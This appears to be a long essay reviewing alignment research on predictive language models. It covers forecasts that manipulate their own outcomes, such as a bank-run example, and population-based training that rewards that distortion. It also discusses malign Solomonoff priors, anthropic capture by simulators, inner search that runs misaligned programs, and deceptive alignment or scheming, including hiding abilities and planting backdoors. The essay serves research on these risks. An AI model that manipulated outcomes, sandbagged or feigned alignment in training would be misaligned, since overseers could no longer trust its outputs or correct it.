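A test would therefore have to offer such an action. Offering a real one could be dangerous, and a fake one would work only if the model processed it as real. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could distinguish the two kinds of system by their behaviour without deceiving the model about its situation. Even then, a model that did not take the action might have the right boundary or might have detected the deception. They hope that the right boundary is the more natural one for a model to learn, or that interpretability tools could check which one it has.

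### Accuracy now and accuracy later

A predictor's boundary determines what it treats as its own to use, while its horizon determines which results it optimizes for. Either can be wrong while the other is right. With the wrong boundary, even a myopic predictor would pay for the password, as long as the answer came before it had to predict. A far-sighted predictor could cause trouble through its forecasts alone, even if its boundary were right.

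Suppose a forecaster first gives the probability of rain on Saturday and later the probability that a street market will go ahead on Sunday. The chance of rain is 0.5, whatever the forecaster says. The market's organisers read the first forecast before they decide. If that forecast is 0.5, they are equally likely to hold the market or cancel it, so an honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.69 nats on each question.

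If the forecaster instead puts the chance of rain at 0.785, its expected loss on that question rises to 0.89. But the organisers are then 95 per cent likely to cancel, so an honest forecast about the market has an expected loss of only 0.20. The total falls from 1.39 nats to 1.09. A myopic predictor would still give the honest forecast about rain, but one that gave the market loss more than about 0.4 times the weight of the rain loss would distort it.

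Hubinger and colleagues list an agent that maximises long-run accuracy as one of the internal structures a language model might have. Such an agent would choose a whole policy for answering, and might accept low accuracy at some steps to make later predictions easier. It could also benefit from hiding its abilities, because its average accuracy would rise if people stopped asking it hard questions.

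### When training rewards the distortion

Training on fixed text does not reward the distorted forecast. If the forecaster is trained on last year's weather and market records, its forecasts cannot change which markets went ahead. Raising its forecast of rain from 0.5 to 0.785 adds 0.20 nats to its loss on the weather without reducing its loss on the markets, so gradient descent pushes the forecast back towards 0.5. Pre-caching, by contrast, can lower later losses without changing the data.

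If the model's forecasts affect the data, the calculation changes. Let fᵢ(p) be the probability of outcome i after the model publishes the forecast p. The expected loss is

J(p) = −Σ fᵢ(p) log pᵢ

A small change in the forecast alters this in two ways:

dJ = −Σ fᵢ(p) d(log pᵢ) − Σ log pᵢ dfᵢ(p)

The first sum measures how the change affects how well the forecast fits the outcomes as they now stand. The second measures how the change shifts the outcomes themselves, and it rewards making outcomes more likely if the forecast already rates them as likely. Ordinary supervised training follows only the first sum, because it takes each recorded outcome as given. So being able to influence the data is not enough to make this kind of training favour the distortion.

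Other kinds of training do include the second effect. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards the forecaster for low total loss over the weekend. The distorted forecast gets an average reward of −1.09 and the honest one −1.39, so training makes the distortion more common. The same happens if developers test many forecasters and keep those with the best records. Neither method requires working out why the distorted forecast did better.

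Even ordinary training can lead a model to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a fund secretly reads a model's forecasts of share prices and buys heavily whenever the model predicts a fall. Many of the predicted falls then turn into rises, while the predicted rises mostly happen. If the model trains on these results, it will gradually stop predicting falls, even if it doesn't plan to and has no information about the fund.

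The way a training method calculates gradients also affects whether it would reward interference with the computer itself. Reading some memory chips rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called row-hammer. If certain parameter values caused a network to corrupt its recorded loss this way and make it look lower, a method that changed each parameter slightly and kept whatever lowered the recorded loss would reinforce that behaviour. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, wouldn't systematically do so, because it differentiates the intended formula for the loss.

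### A forecast of a bank run

Researchers call a forecast performative if making it can change what it is about. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, the forecast may then make itself wrong or make itself come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

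f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is a fixed point if it remains correct after people have read it, so that f(p) = p. The fixed points here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster could honestly give any of them, but they describe very different futures for the bank. The expected log loss is 0.33 nats at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.67 at 0.6, so a forecaster that optimized only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safe bank to the failing one.

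The forecaster could lower its expected loss further by slightly exaggerating the chance of a run. Its expected loss is lowest, at 0.25 nats, when it forecasts about 0.97, which makes the actual chance 0.94. A forecaster that minimised J would therefore make a bank run almost certain in order to save 0.07 nats compared with an honest forecast of 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities that resulted from it.

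Training that holds the outcome fixed at each update doesn't select the future that is easier to predict, which makes it safer than minimising J. If the forecaster keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that followed from the last one, it ends at an honest forecast, but which one depends on where it starts. From 0.55 it moves down to 0.1, and from 0.65 it moves up to 0.9. The forecaster may therefore still settle on a forecast that ruins the bank.

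### Changing the question or the score

One remedy is to design a better scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for questions with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one. These rules are impractical because they penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee a nearly honest forecast.

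Another remedy is to predict the outcome under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. No single probability can be correct, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of policy.

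Conditional forecasts create a new problem because only one policy will go ahead, so forecasts about the others are never scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a choice between two actions that lead to a good outcome with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a probability of 0.2, the decision-maker chooses the second and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The forecaster has steered the decision towards the worse action because its result is easier to predict.

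Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract each one's score from the other's:

score₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂)

and the reverse for the second predictor. If they disagree about an action, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose the first predictor gives the better action a probability of 0.2 and the second honestly gives it 0.5. The decision-maker takes that action anyway, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 nats worse than its rival's. If both lie, either can gain by telling the truth. Moving to an easier question doesn't help, because it helps both predictors equally and the benefit cancels out.

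Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor were much better than the other at forecasting particular actions, it would gain by steering the decision towards them. In a toy environment, models trained on this zero-sum score did not learn to manipulate the outcome, even though the environment rewarded manipulation. The same training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than removing the incentive did.

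Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail for performative forecasts, including conditional ones. One of their solutions is to score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast p and the probability f(p) that results from it. For a yes-or-no event, the score could be (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes of the same forecast. On average this equals (p − f(p))², which is zero at every fixed point, so the forecaster gains nothing by choosing a future that is easier to predict. But the score requires two independent outcomes, and a newspaper's forecast about a particular bank produces only one.

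### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning systems pick up incentives to change their own data. An incentive is hidden if a system would not learn to act on it even with plenty of capacity and training. The first test closely resembles the example of the street market. At each step, a model predicts two random numbers with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will not vary at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the present loss on average, but makes the next step easier.

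Models trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test by keeping their predictions near zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With large populations, the models often learned to make the distorted prediction, even though the loss function was the same and each model still trained only on its present loss.

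In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to ignore future rewards, so a myopic agent should defect. Agents trained by a simple reinforcement method almost always did, but those that also went through population-based training often cooperated.

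Part of the reason is that selection between models works over a longer period than each model's own training. But agents also cooperated when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is now receiving the reward for that earlier move. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can make a similar mistake without any selection between models. In three of five runs with no weight on future rewards, it settled on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Giving future rewards no weight therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

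Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, a remedy that moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a model makes the next step easier, another model benefits. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level in both tests, but with ten models and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, where a model predicted which news articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. With population-based training, the model became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a weak model might pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

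No comparable test on language models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest work is on forecasters that search for evidence. *AlphaBet* reduced a language model's Brier score by about 14 per cent on each of two benchmarks, partly because the model learned to find better evidence, but the model could not influence the events. A proper test would let a model's early forecasts affect later questions in a simulation, then check whether those forecasts departed from the model's best estimates.

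### Whether gradient descent would produce such a system

There is a good argument that training on fixed text will not produce a predictor that manipulates the world. Gradient descent builds an ability in small steps, each of which has to reduce the loss. Suppose that midway through an article about European law, a model gives some probability to a plea asking its operators to send it only zeros. If the plea worked, the model's later predictions would be almost perfect. But the article's text is fixed, so any probability the model gives to the plea increases its loss. Training would remove the habit long before it became an effective strategy.

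On this argument, a planner that only manages the model's own computation is not dangerous. If its estimates are poor, the model's predictions will be poor until training corrects the estimates. The planner would become dangerous if it chose steps for their effects outside the computer, but training on fixed text does not reward that.

One reply is that a model can have a tendency that training never specifically rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues think gradient descent, especially during reinforcement learning after pre-training, might repurpose the machinery a model uses to predict people's long-term plans so that the model pursues long-term aims itself. A defender of the argument can answer that a model can predict planners without being one, and that a model that never plans its own effects on the world would be simpler and just as accurate. But it is uncertain which model would be simpler,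 since both need the planning machinery.

Faulty reasoning could also lead to manipulation. Suppose researchers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then have it read papers about whichever material it names. The model gives pyrite a high probability, but it also predicts that papers on pyrite will be confusing and hard to predict. It should keep that probability and expect to read confusing papers. A model that judged each possible future by its overall plausibility might instead give pyrite a lower probability. It would then be choosing its answer partly for its effect on what it read next, even though nothing had rewarded it for this. Training would tend to correct this error wherever it increased the loss, but might not correct it in every unfamiliar case.

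Hudson identifies other ways for a predictor to become manipulative when no gradient passes through its effect on the outcome. In one, the model contains a search that chooses predictions by their expected score. Such a model might be trained on historical data, where its predictions can't affect anything, and then used where they can. In training, maximising the expected score and reporting its beliefs would have produced identical predictions. Once the bank's customers began to read its forecasts, maximising the expected score would lead it to announce a 97 per cent chance of a run.

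Selection can also happen outside the training process. If companies keep the forecasting models with the best records and retire the rest, they select models roughly as population-based training did in the experiments. A model that happened to make its customers more predictable would have a better record, and its developers might copy it without knowing why it did so well.

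## A predictor that finds and runs a misaligned program

A predictor with the right goal, horizon and boundary can still produce harmful output if it uses a program it has found for part of its work. Hubinger and colleagues see this as another risk of managing internal resources efficiently, because one way to solve a subproblem is to search over algorithms until one works. They call it a tiling or forwarding problem, meaning that the systems a safe system creates are not automatically safe.

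Suppose a predictor has to predict the next row in a long table of a warehouse's daily orders. It doesn't know the rule behind the orders, so it tests small programs on the first thousand rows and keeps one that reproduces them all. Many programs would pass this test. One applies a simple restocking rule. Another contains a planner whose goal is to get the warehouse to buy a certain chemical. This planner gets the early rows right because it has calculated that it will keep running only if it does. The predictor can't distinguish the two programs by this test. If it runs the second one and the company orders whatever the predictor predicts, the program will predict an order for the chemical and the company will buy it.

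Like gradient descent in the example of the maze with red doors, the predictor selects a program by its results, and those results fit more than one objective.

Hubinger and colleagues think the problem is harder for predictors than for aligned agents. An aligned agent would avoid building a misaligned AI because it would regard the result as bad, and a predictor has no such reason. A predictor does have a reason to reject a program that will predict badly, but a program can do harm without losing accuracy. In the example of the bank run, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true and score equally well, so a program that always chose the run would not lower the predictor's score. And when a user asks what a researcher would have written in an imaginary world, no true answer ever arrives to score the prediction against. The aligned agent's advantage is also limited, because it may want to check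 a program but be unable to.

### Simple universes inside Solomonoff induction

The oldest version of this worry concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program a general-purpose computer can run. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the total weight behind a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict what follows 0101, the method compares M(01010) with M(01011). If two programs fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight.

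In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that agents with their own aims would control part of this weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with the example of predicting what someone will type next. One program could simulate that person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. The second program needs far more computation but may well be shorter, because the universe's starting state was probably simpler than the room's. A third program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

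The shortest program is sometimes as roundabout as the third one sounds. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program would then be one brief command that passes ordinary Python, as quoted text, to the interpreter.

The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and in some of these universes intelligent beings evolve and gradually take control.
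2. These beings discover that their universe is simple, and so realise that anyone who uses Solomonoff induction gives it considerable weight.
3. They work out which parts of their universe such a program would be likely to read as its output.
4. They make those parts match the data that some other civilisation is trying to predict, so their program keeps its weight as the data comes in.
5. When that civilisation relies on a prediction for an important decision, they change the output to suit themselves.

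Xu guesses that the first step takes few bytes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, takes 6 bytes in one programming language. Adding a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading one cell might bring the total to 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. The data that identifies one particular important decision would contain at least about a million bytes. Any program that fits this data has to be long, and specifying an extra universe adds little to its length.

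The argument depends on whether the roundabout program is shorter than programs that predict the data directly. A direct program has to specify where in the universe the data comes from, and locating a particular camera on a particular planet takes many bits. Beings who wanted to influence decisions would look for such cameras themselves, so the roundabout program can omit some of that description.

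### Computation and the main replies

Solomonoff induction does not penalise programs for long running times, so its programs can simulate billions of years of history, and the beings inside them can simulate other civilisations. Nothing like this could happen inside a real predictor, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly.

One proposal is to use a speed prior, which also divides each program's weight by its running time. A program that takes 10³⁰ steps then loses about 100 bits. This favours programs that predict directly, although Xu notes that a program simulating a universe with unusually fast inhabitants might still outweigh them.

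Another proposal, from a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), is to consider only programs below a fixed length and running time. If some good predictor within those limits takes 1,000 bits to write, the method still guarantees that its total log loss, over all the data it ever sees, will exceed that predictor's by at most about 1,000 bits. A second commenter objects that this guarantee allows a few disastrous predictions. An agent that had predicted perfectly for years could give the truth a probability of one in a million on a single decision, which would use up only about 20 of the 1,000 bits.

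The second commenter also points out that a full simulation of our universe would exceed any realistic time limit. The best program within the limit might be a more efficient learning algorithm, with its own preferences among explanations and possibly its own goals. A time limit would therefore rule out the simulated civilisations, but not necessarily a misaligned program.

Other objections apply even when computation is unlimited. One is that a program must be longer to predict well and then turn harmful than to simply predict well. Xu replies that the turn adds no length because the program contains no instruction for it, and the beings inside work out that strategy for themselves. Another objection is that civilisations with different aims would cancel one another out. Xu answers that the simplest one may have most of the weight, or that a hundred equal ones could agree to each act one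 time in a hundred.

It is harder to explain how the beings would know what to change. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* prompted a long exchange about this. A critic argued that nothing inside a universe can reveal which of its events a program copies to its output, so even very intelligent inhabitants could do no better than chance. Christiano replied that an honest program has a similar problem, because hardly any simple rule for extracting data from a universe would pick out the contents of one hard drive. A civilisation that understood its physics could write its message in many conspicuous places at once, such as the most energetic events in its universe. Christiano thought that at least one of these would be much easier to pick out than a camera that people had built for other reasons. He added that even if the civilisation had only a 1 per cent chance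 of attempting this, its program would lose only about 7 bits of weight. Both sides are estimating the lengths of programs that nobody can write, so it is hard to be confident in either estimate.

Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument but came to accept part of it. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting, so its hypotheses must account for why the data comes from a robot's sensors and not from, say, the inside of a star. Beings in another universe who care about decision-makers would be a simple explanation. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that Solomonoff induction probably isn't malign in practice.

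### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

If unlimited computation is the problem, a strict limit might solve it. Christiano framed this as a question about circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain an agent with its own aims. The question is interesting only for tasks that don't require such an agent. Some tasks do require one, since a circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves in a game must contain something like the opponent.

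Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain such an agent. An agent that predicts well only to serve some other goal has to work out, in effect, that it should predict well. A circuit without this reasoning would make the same predictions with fewer gates. The intuition is difficult to prove because the agent's reasoning and the work of predicting could be so entangled that no efficient procedure would separate them.

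Hubinger gave a conditional argument for the opposite answer in 2019. It starts with a varied set of tasks, such as classifying a picture after seeing some labelled examples. The argument then has four steps:

1. Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score on these tasks works by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one task the search finds a deceptive policy.
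3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, which begins by drawing one of the originals at random.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is then the same circuit, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The last step holds because a circuit π has the same expected score on the large task as its average over the N original ones:

V(π) = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(π)

The proof is sound, but it would work equally well for any other property a policy might have, so the conclusion about deception depends entirely on the two assumptions.

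The second assumption is plausible because the quickest search may not find the quickest program. Suppose one search takes 100 units of computation to find a simple program that takes 400 units to run, while another takes 2,000 units to find a program that runs in 50. A circuit under pressure to save total computation will use the first search, which takes 500 units in all instead of 2,050, even though it finds the slower program. That program uses 350 units more than the task requires, and a planner could use those extra units to work out whether it was still in training.

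The first assumption, that the smallest circuit would search for a policy instead of having the right policies built in, is more doubtful. Hubinger argues that built-in policies take up more space with every additional task, while a search procedure stays the same size. For example, it is hard to imagine a much better way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function than a method like gradient descent. Critics reply that a real system faces a limited range of tasks, and that a combination of good heuristics might handle them with less computation than a search. They also note that gradient descent trains a network whose size and running time are already fixed, rather than looking for the smallest circuit, so leaving layers unused saves nothing. If both assumptions hold, limiting computation can't guarantee safety by itself, though Hubinger leaves open whether it could be part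 of a solution.

### Anthropic capture

An agent with its own aims may be able to influence a predictor that never runs it, as long as the predictor believes the agent exists. Hubinger and colleagues call it "anthropic capture" when a predictor comes to believe that its data comes from a simulation, and so predicts whatever the people or AIs running the simulation would make happen next. A future misaligned AI might run many simulations of the predictor to gain this influence.

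The danger applies to a general inductor, a predictor that considers every process that could have produced its data and updates the probability of each one as data arrives. Solomonoff induction is the extreme example. A predictor might instead have a fixed, physical account of how its data gets from the world into its training set. It would then treat a simulated copy of the data as a different source and have no reason to predict what that source would show.

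Improbable prompts make the problem worse. Suppose a general inductor initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to being in a simulation whose operators would show it whatever the user's prompt describes. The user then asks it to continue a text about an event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the ordinary world. The simulation is now about a hundred times as likely as the ordinary explanation, so the inductor will almost certainly predict what the operators would do. Even if the operators staged the event only one time in a hundred, the two explanations would be equally likely.

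Better prompts can't remove this risk, since anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Asking only about the past would reduce the chance of predicting text by a powerful AI in the real world, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from simulators. The predictor might never represent the possibility of a simulation, since training doesn't require it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that relying on this is safe, because a sufficiently general search over explanations will include simulations. They conclude that only interpretability tools could give real confidence.

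Limited computation is less of a safeguard here than it was against simulated civilisations, because a model can reason about what simulators would probably want without simulating them. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, argues that any sufficiently powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason well about what other universes contain. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the argument doesn't really depend on Solomonoff induction. Another commenter replied to Kosoy that people seldom let such abstract arguments override what is in front of them. Kosoy answered that people do counterintuitive things because they believe gods will send them to heaven or hell.

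Training provides some evidence against simulation. If a hypothesis predicts that simulators will visibly interfere in 1 per cent of documents, a thousand ordinary documents will reduce its relative weight by a factor of about 23,000. But those documents are no evidence against the hypothesis that simulators are waiting for one important decision. Wyeth argues that moments distinctive enough to describe briefly must eventually become rare, so this hypothesis should also lose weight as they pass without interference. That would be slow, however, and the weight left on interference could affect the inductor's predictions for many years.

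### Whether oversight or unseen search comes first

Hubinger and colleagues propose two remedies for searches inside a predictor. The first is to have the model notice when it is searching over algorithms and check that the search is safe. Developers could train for this with methods such as relaxed adversarial training, in which an adversary describes kinds of situations where the model might behave unacceptably, without having to construct an actual input. The checks have to work by the time the model can run such searches. If checking a search is harder than running one, the model will for a time be able to find and run programs that nobody can check.

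The second remedy is to do the hard thinking in a chain of thought. Each forward pass would then be too weak to search over programs, while many passes together could still solve difficult problems. A hundred forward passes that build on one another can also carry out a check much too long for one pass, so a model may be able to oversee a search before it can run that search in a single pass. But the remedy still works only if the combined passes become capable of this oversight before any single pass becomes capable of the search.

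Nobody seems to have measured directly which ability comes first, but several experiments on real networks are relevant. The Sokoban result is discouraging because researchers tentatively concluded that the network did not search, even though it was already making possible routes compete. Its search over routes on a small board is also far simpler than a search over programs in a large language model would be.

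Self-auditing is at an early stage too. In Lindsey's experiments, even the best Claude models usually failed to notice and name a concept added to their activations. An unsafe search would presumably be much harder to recognise than a single concept. Researchers' external tools are also limited, since the tracing method applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku gave no satisfying insight for most prompts.

There is no good evidence that any language model searches over programs within a forward pass. The closest example is the sequence transformer, which finds a temporary model and runs it. But it chooses only among linear models, which are too simple to contain a planner. Searching over programs in general would be much harder. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, and a network with a hundred layers couldn't test them one after another. It would have to test many at once or use learned hints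 to skip nearly all of them.

Current models also depend heavily on written reasoning for difficult problems. The smaller model trained with RLP, for example, scored far lower when its thoughts had to be short. As long as models depend on written reasoning this way for the hardest tasks, most of the thinking that could include a search over programs happens in text, although the text may not accurately reflect the model's internal processing.

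Some design choices increase what a model can do between one readable word and the next. Fast Quiet-STaR trains a model to do without its written thoughts, and looped models such as Ouro add steps of computation to each token without adding text. Both make models more efficient, but if developers continue in this direction, unseen search could become possible sooner, without any advance in the methods for overseeing it.

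## Whether the inner planner would aim only at prediction

Training could in principle turn a whole model into a planner that, like the one in the warehouse program, predicts correctly only to serve another goal. Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely for a model trained to predict than for one trained on almost any other goal. They know of no other approach that might be both safe and competitive and has an easier inner alignment problem.

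If an agent with a goal other than prediction pursued that goal through its predictions, it would lose accuracy and training would correct it. Such an agent could do well at next-token prediction essentially only by predicting accurately now in order to pursue its goal later. This strategy, called deceptive alignment, is therefore the main alternative to an agent that aims only at prediction.

### Five models and their cameras

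Hubinger and colleagues compare possible models by their "cameras". The term comes from a thought experiment about a predictor trained on footage of a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the camera, the predictor should still forecast a picture of a diamond, because it predicts what the camera will show and not what is in the vault. For a language model, they use "camera" to mean the whole process that turns the state of the world into training text, including what people publish online and how developers collect, filter and tokenise it.

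| Kind of model | What its camera tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimising its own loss | Text in the training set, assuming it is in training | Lowest expected loss on that text |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | The policy with the best total score |
| Deceptive agent | Whatever it values, such as the number of paperclips | The best result for that value |
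| General inductor | Every process that could have produced the data | Predictions weighted by how likely each process is |
| Predictor with a physical camera | For example, what certain websites show from 2015 to 2022 | What the camera will most likely show next |

They hope the model will be the predictor with a physical camera. In training, it would give the same answers as an agent minimising its own loss, but their answers could differ in use, when there is no training set. The agent would have to predict what text it would see if it were still in training, while the predictor would only have to predict what its camera would show.

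### How long a goal takes to specify

A model can do well on the training objective through three kinds of alignment. An internally aligned model has the goal of prediction written into its parameters. A corrigibly aligned model stores only a pointer to the goal and uses its knowledge of the world to identify that goal. A deceptively aligned model stores a different goal and works out at runtime that predicting well will serve that goal.

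Deceptive models seem to have an advantage because they don't need to store information about the training objective. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to perform well, so the goal can be as simple as possible. If training favours simple models, it might favour deceptive ones.

The size of this advantage depends on how much longer the intended goal is. Hubinger and colleagues measure length given a good model of the world, since every competent model needs one anyway. By this measure the prediction goal is very short, because nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, and little is left to specify beyond keeping log loss low. By contrast, a model internally aligned with "satisfy human preferences" would have to store what those preferences are. Even a pointer to them would have to distinguish them from everything else the model knows about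 people, such as what they say they want or which button they press.

Suppose the shortest long-term goal takes 20 bits, the prediction goal takes 22, and a pointer to human preferences takes 60 (these numbers are invented). If training favoured short goals as strongly as Solomonoff induction favours short programs, deception would outweigh honest prediction by four to one and an honest attempt to satisfy human preferences by about a trillion to one.

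*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by Hubinger, analyses deception under two accounts of training. If training has high path dependence, the final model depends heavily on what it learned first. The model might begin by pursuing a rough substitute for the training objective, such as producing grammatical text, and later come to understand the training objective itself. If the substitute is still wrong by then, gradient descent can improve performance by making the model pursue the training objective as a means of achieving the substitute. This is less likely for a training objective with a short description, because gradient descent can correct the substitute sooner.

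If training has low path dependence, it produces much the same model whatever route it takes, and a general bias toward simplicity determines which one. In that case, a short training objective helps by removing most of the difference in length. Hubinger chose these two accounts because researchers understand very little about which models gradient descent tends to produce, so any calculation in bits is only an illustration.

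The argument also compares prediction with only one long-term goal at a time. If a thousand long-term goals each took 22 bits, none would be simpler than prediction, but together they would outweigh it by a thousand to one. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives some weight to a loose version of this counting argument, but treats it as a reason to be agnostic about what training favors rather than to expect deception. The simplicity argument removes a strong reason to expect deceptive predictors, but it doesn't show that honest ones are more likely.

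### Specifying the camera

Log loss alone doesn't define the prediction goal, which also depends on how the world produces the model's data. The training text doesn't determine how to extend that process to new cases. Suppose a model trained on web pages up to 2022 has to predict pages from 2030, when AI systems might write most of the web and choose what goes into training sets. It could predict what the original developers would have collected or what anyone would collect, and both rules fit the old data equally well.

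Hubinger and colleagues think the simplest rule is probably to consider every possible source of the data. That would make the model a general inductor, which risks anthropic capture. A safer predictor would need extra bits to store a restriction to physical cameras. A deceptive model could leave out that restriction and infer, whenever it needed to, which way of extending the data would gain it the most power. They worry that such a rule may be the shortest description of a camera that looks right in training.

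However, a deceptive model needs a camera for its own goal. To maximise paperclips, it must be able to judge how many there are in any state of the world, including states where it is unclear what counts as a paperclip. The comparison therefore depends on which camera takes longer to specify, and nobody knows either length for a real network. If the physical restriction took 15 bits and the paperclip camera 12, the invented numbers above would give totals of 37 bits for honest prediction and 32 for deception, and deception's advantage would grow from 4:1 to 32:1. If the paperclip camera took 20 bits instead, honest prediction would be ahead by 8:1.

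One proposal is to make the intended camera shorter by collecting data as simply as possible. A complete record of a fixed list of websites would be easier to describe than a mixture assembled with dozens of filters. Another proposal is to train a separate camera model that turns information about the world into data. Strong pressure to run quickly would make it hard for that model to work as a general inductor.

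Developers have moved away from simply collecting training data. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2023 that they were cleaning it more and more strictly. More recently, researchers have changed the data mixture to improve alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained on extra text discussing AI positively behaved better, even after post-training. Adding the text only in the final 10 per cent of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. This may be worth doing to improve a chat model's character, but it complicates the process that produces the training data, which could weaken one of the reasons to expect a plain predictor underneath.

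### What scheming costs a model on a budget

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to get power later. A schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also undermines people before then, for example by putting backdoors in code, it needs consistent cover stories.

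Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, that decision uses 0.1 per cent of the computation. Storing a more complicated goal might take at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. Carlsmith therefore guesses that a schemer loses more from the extra reasoning than it gains from the simpler goal.

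The two percentages measure different resources, but the power law for the Pythia models gives a rough way to compare their effects on loss. Under that law, losing a millionth of the parameters would raise the part of the loss that training can still remove by roughly 0.000008 per cent. If computation followed a similar law, losing a thousandth of it would raise that part of the loss by about 0.008 per cent. The second increase is a thousand times larger, but both are tiny, and Carlsmith warns that such differences could disappear in the noise of a training run that isn't optimised very hard.

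If a model allocates its own computation, how much scheming raises its loss depends on what else it could have done with that computation. Suppose that deciding to play along takes one of the six units in the forum example. On an ordinary day, the best allocation leaves one unit unused, so scheming doesn't raise the loss. On the day of a major AI release, scheming displaces the weekly posting pattern, and the loss rises by 0.12 nats per token. Scheming would therefore raise the training loss only when computation is scarce, and a model that manages its computation well could postpone scheming until it had a unit to spare.

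A schemer could also save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time. Carlsmith notes that gradient descent might then fix the conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then try only to do well in training. This is speculative, but it would make scheming that saves computation this way somewhat unstable.

### Awareness, horizons and frequent correction

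To deceive its trainers, a model has to understand that it is a model in training. Hubinger and colleagues think this situational awareness helps only slightly with predicting text, so a predictor may lack it for a long time. In a comment on their post, Pfau found this hard to reconcile with their concern that predictors might reason about being in a simulation. Pfau also expected situational awareness to become more useful as data cleaning became stricter. For example, a model that knows its developers removed duplicate passages can infer that a long passage it has already seen is unlikely to appear again.

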